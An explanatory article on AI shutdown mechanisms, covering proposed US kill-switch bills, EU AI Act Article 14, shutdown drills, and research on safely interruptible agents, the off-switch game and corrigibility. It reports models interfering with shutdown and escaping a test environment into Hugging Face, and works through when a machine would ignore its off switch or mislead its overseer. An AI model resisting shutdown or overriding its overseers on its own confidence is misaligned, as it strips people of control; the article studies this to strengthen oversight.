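Throttling, or slowing the system down, avoids some of this disruption. Suppose a developer limits each customer to a tenth of its usual request rate. A hospital can still use the model for its most urgent cases, while an agent that needs 10,000 requests to break into a network takes ten hours instead of one, which gives investigators nine more hours. But throttling won't stop an agent that needs only one more request to delete a database.

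A shutdown ordered in one country can also cut off users in another. The University of Surrey describes a paper that responds to action by the US Department of Commerce in June 2026 and warns Britain of a "foreign kill switch". The paper recommends running advanced AI locally, recording the risk of losing access on national risk registers, and negotiating guarantees of access between governments. But a local copy that keeps working in a British hospital after a foreign government orders a shutdown would also keep working if the model were dangerous. A local operator with its own tested switch would reduce this conflict between access and safety, but two operators may disagree about when to shut the model down.

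### Who may order a stop

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. The draft text covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them.

These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says they would also have to be able to throttle the system. But the draft bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security only to consider mandating graduated measures, including throttling, disabling single capabilities and moving dependent services to a backup. Companies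 would have to build these only if the department's rules required it. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

In an emergency, the Secretary could order a company to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, as the government could not shut down the system directly. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, and officials would then check. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to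 $20 million a day.

The order requires a "covered incident." One type must involve at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but another requires only that the system pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum harm. Software agents do this fairly often in small ways, so the Secretary would have wide discretion over when to act.

The draft may also fail to cover the kind of case that worries lawmakers most. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The draft excludes incidents during structured testing and is aimed at systems that companies already sell. A lawyer could argue that both limits exclude an unreleased model under test. The department could reply that the test ended when the models got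 out, but clearer wording would settle this before an emergency.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the companies decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). ITPro reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

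A third proposal, the Frontier Act, covers development as well as finished products. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could apply to an unreleased model that the Kill Switch Act might not cover.

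Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, whatever they cost to develop. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them effectively while they run. That person must be able to disregard the system's output and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 14 does not mention throttling. It also requires that the people in charge understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

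| Measure | Kind of stop | Who decides | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Stopping inference, suspending users and full shutdown; throttling if the rules add it | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a covered incident | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Shutdown | The company | Fast-track blocked in the Senate; House bill introduced |
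| Frontier Act | Suspending or restricting development | The Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Interruption that ends in a safe state | The person overseeing the system | Law since 2024, with duties taking effect in stages |

The European stop is the most like a machine's emergency button, because the person working with the system can use it. That person may notice a bad hiring decision long before a government does, but can stop only one employer's use of the model, whereas the Kill Switch Act could stop the model for everyone.

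### Arguments over a mandatory switch

Supporters of a mandatory switch point out that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority and a process for shutting down a rogue model. Guccione accepts that a switch would not make AI secure by itself, but thinks it would set a minimum standard for emergencies and give customers something they can verify, rather than having to rely on a vendor's assurances.

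Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that a legal minimum can become a "false baseline of safety" that companies meet but don't exceed. He also thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it. Paul objected to the breadth of Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

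Paul's point is weaker against the Kill Switch Act because the bill's thresholds exclude nearly all medical software, although a prescription program could still rely on a model that the bill covers. Thierer is probably right about speed, since an attack by software can be over in minutes and an order requires a finding by one department and consultation with two other officials. Most of the bill's benefit would come from requiring companies to be able to stop their own systems, because their staff can act without waiting for an order. The emergency power matters mainly when a company refuses to act, perhaps because a shutdown would be very expensive.

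The draft of Lieu and Moran's bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. This counts against Reason's further suggestion that the bill may be a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after the disclosure.

The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss. Wrongly stopping a widely used model could do great harm, and the order stays in force during the company's appeal. Under the trip threshold formula, a high C means a full shutdown requires strong evidence, but weaker evidence can justify suspending one account. This favours laws that require graduated measures over laws that require only a switch. A secretary whose only option is to stop everything may wait too long, or may cut off a thousand hospitals' access to the model because of one customer.

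### Shutdown drills

A shutdown switch that has never been tested may not work when it is needed. ITPro reports that the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells data-security software, so it benefits from alarming results, but the finding would be worrying even if the true figure were much lower.

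The faults build up because AI services change constantly. Somebody adds a group of servers, connects a new tool or gives an agent a longer-lasting key, and the shutdown procedure no longer covers everything. Suppose such a change breaks the procedure once every five years on average, without anyone noticing. By the λT/2 formula used earlier for valves, the average chance that the procedure is broken when needed is about 10% with yearly drills and under 1% with monthly drills. After five years without a drill, the procedure is more likely to be broken than not.

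A useful drill measures the time from the decision to shut down the system to the last action the system completes. Staff can plant a harmless test agent with its own credentials and a scheduled task, then see whether the shutdown stops the agent, revokes the credentials and cancels the task. They should also check that dependent services switch to their fallbacks, and that the person with authority to order a shutdown can be reached in the middle of the night.

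A shutdown drill of the whole service may be too disruptive, so an operator might stop one region at a time. Like a partial valve test, this finds only some of the faults. It could miss a single program that every region depends on, or a backup that can handle one region's customers but not everyone's. Customers can practise the rest of the drill themselves by working without the model for an hour.

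The draft Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the ability to stop their AI systems and provides for audits after an emergency order. It does not explicitly require drills, though rules issued under it could. A drill would also make a false baseline less likely, because stopping 5,000 servers in front of an inspector is harder than meeting a requirement on paper.

### Learning to avoid interruption

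Drills work well for valves because a valve behaves the same way in a test and in an emergency, but an AI system might behave differently. In controlled experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

This could arise through learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a worker switches the robot off and carries it in. The worker only wants to keep it dry, but the robot loses reward each time and may learn to stay indoors even when it isn't raining.

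Whether it does so depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each action they move its estimate towards a target, made up of the reward r just received and the value of the next step, reduced by a factor γ because it lies in the future:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (value of the best next action)

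Sarsa target = r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose indoor work earns 7 points, outdoor work earns 10, and rain leads to an interruption on half of all trips outside, which then earn nothing. If we ignore γ and the walk to the yard, Sarsa values going out at 5, the average of 10 and 0, because it includes the forced returns, so the robot stays indoors. Q-learning values going out by the best action available in the yard, which is still worth 10, so the robot doesn't learn from the interruptions to avoid the yard and keeps going out.

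Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it eventually behaves in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa doesn't, but would with a small change to its update. The proof requires the system to keep exploring, so interruptions cannot become so frequent that it stops gathering experience of what it would do without them.

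The result is reassuring but narrow. A system that behaves as if nobody will interrupt it takes no precautions against interruption, so a robot might be carrying glass over its head when the worker switches it off. The problem returns in another form with several learners, because one can learn from the others being interrupted. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) showed that learners can avoid this if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

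Developers also train many language models with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what the model actually did. If an interrupted task earns no reward, training can favour whatever behaviour prevented interruptions in earlier tasks. None of these results covers a system that already has information about its off switch and plans ahead.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a machine whose goal is to satisfy its overseer's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are, would leave its off switch working.

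Suppose the machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. It has three options:

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Deferring means proposing the action and letting the overseer allow it or switch the machine off. An overseer who always judged correctly would allow only the good actions, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6.

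Deferring is best because the overseer has information that the machine lacks. Now let the overseer make the wrong choice with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better than acting only while the overseer's error rate, e, is below 0.4. Deferring is worth 5 if the overseer is wrong 10% of the time, but only 1 if the overseer is wrong half the time, and the machine then does better by ignoring the switch.

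If the machine gives the action a probability p of being good, acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e. Deferring is better than acting when

e < 1 − p

A machine has a reason to defer to an overseer only if the overseer's error rate is lower than the machine's estimate of its own. If the machine estimates a 99% chance that it is right, the overseer must err less than 1% of the time.

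If the overseer never blocks a good action but approves 40% of bad ones, the rate Yan found among people who had to decide on every action, deferring yields 6 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 4.4, still more than twice the value of acting alone. Even an overseer who approved everything would leave the machine no worse off than acting alone. Only wrongly blocked actions can make deferring worse than that, so false stops weaken the machine's reason to accept the switch, much as they do with pilots and factory workers.

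The most serious objection is that the machine may be overconfident and ignore its overseer when it most needs one. Suppose it estimates p as 0.95 and e as 0.1, but the true value of p is 0.6. It calculates 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it acts. With the correct p, acting yields 2 and deferring yields 5. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows more generally that a machine with a mistaken model of what people want may refuse to shut down.

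A machine's confidence can cause trouble even when it is justified. As the machine learns more about its overseer's wishes, it gains less by asking, so its incentive to defer weakens. Defenders can fairly answer that, within the game, a machine that knows better than its overseer should sometimes act alone. But people outside the game have no easy way to tell whether a machine's confidence is justified.

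The game also assumes that the machine values what the overseer values. If training has given it some other goal, the overseer's veto only obstructs that goal. The machine might still formally comply by giving the overseer misleading information and then deferring to the resulting decision. The result therefore gives designers a reason to preserve a system's uncertainty about what people want, but no way to confirm that a particular system has that uncertainty.

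Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined another approach in *Corrigibility*, making the machine indifferent to the switch. If the machine expects a value of 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, the designer adds 2 to the value of shutting down. The machine then gains nothing by preventing or provoking a shutdown. Unlike deference in the off-switch game, this does not depend on the machine being unsure of its own judgment. But an indifferent machine has no reason to keep its switch working or to build one into any program it creates, so people would have to do both.
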